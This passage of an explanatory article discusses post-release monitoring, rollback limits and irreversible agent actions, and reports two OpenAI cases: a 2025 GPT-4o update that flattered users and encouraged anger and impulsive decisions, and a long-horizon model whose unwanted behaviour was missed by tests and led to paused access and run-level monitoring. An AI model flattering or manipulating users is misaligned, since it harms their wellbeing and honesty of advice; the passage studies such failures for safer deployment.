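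Some effects on shared resources appear only when everyone uses the same version. To detect them, an operator can run a switchback experiment, which alternates the whole company between the current version and the candidate at set intervals, such as every week. Reviewers then deal with only one agent at a time, but habits and unfinished work carry over from one period to the next.

As with candidate A, a falling average can be misleading, so monitoring has to cover the tasks as well as the scores. Anthropic recommends more monitoring after release because pre-release tests could not have produced many of its findings. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it can't reliably link the separate requests that other companies' agents send to its models, so those companies may be the only ones able to notice a change in how people use their agents.

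Rolling back restores the old agent but can't undo what the candidate has already done. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 27% of 40-action runs would include at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share may be lower. An agent that works only in a sandbox can avoid most of this risk.

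Data that a model produced can also remain after the model is rolled back. In the photo-tagging example, the withdrawn model's labels stay in the data set, and the next model will learn from them unless the developers can find and remove them. A team can prepare for this by recording which version of an agent produced each item and keeping a copy of the data from before the release.

People's expectations are harder to restore. Some developers in METR's study were unwilling to work without AI, even when they were paid and chose their own tasks. Users may keep sending harder work for some time after a rollback.

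### Two cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has described two cases in which problems appeared after a model was deployed. In the first, an update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The model flattered users and encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that a model update had done well in offline tests and in a live trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for excessive agreement and released the update. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened the signal that kept the model from being too agreeable.

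Gaps in testing explain this case better than self-induced shift. The problem became obvious within days, before users had much time to change what they asked for, and a direct test for flattery could have found it before release. The live trial used real people but measured whether they liked the answers, which was a poor guide to whether the answers were good for them. Longer-term reactions may still have mattered. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

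The second case appears in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI had given some employees access to a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During this limited use, the company observed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed, and it paused access. It then built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole runs, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

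Self-induced shift had a larger role here. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that employees used the model for extended, open-ended work, including mathematical research. The model's new ability to persist made such work possible, but it also gave the model more chances to do something unwanted. For example, if an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step, it will make at least one in about 1% of 100-step runs and 39% of 5,000-step runs. Short tests could therefore miss a problem that is common in long runs.

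But the longer runs were foreseeable, since OpenAI had trained the model for them. Its account does not depend on users having changed their behaviour in ways that testers could not have anticipated. A gap in testing is therefore still the better explanation, although the untested work was of a kind that the new model made possible. OpenAI concludes that useful tests should match the length and mix of runs in real use, and reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in deployment.

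Tests built from past failures reflect the model that failed, and people may use the next model for different tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can foresee every behaviour. According to a summary by AI Brief (2026), the company has also tried to predict how new models will behave after release, in a study of about 1.3 million conversations. Its overall predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. If such a method predicted 2 failures per 1,000 conversations, an error of that size would mean a true rate of about 1.3 or 3 per 1,000. That is precise enough to distinguish a rare failure from a common one, but not to confirm a gain of two percentage points in an agent's success rate.
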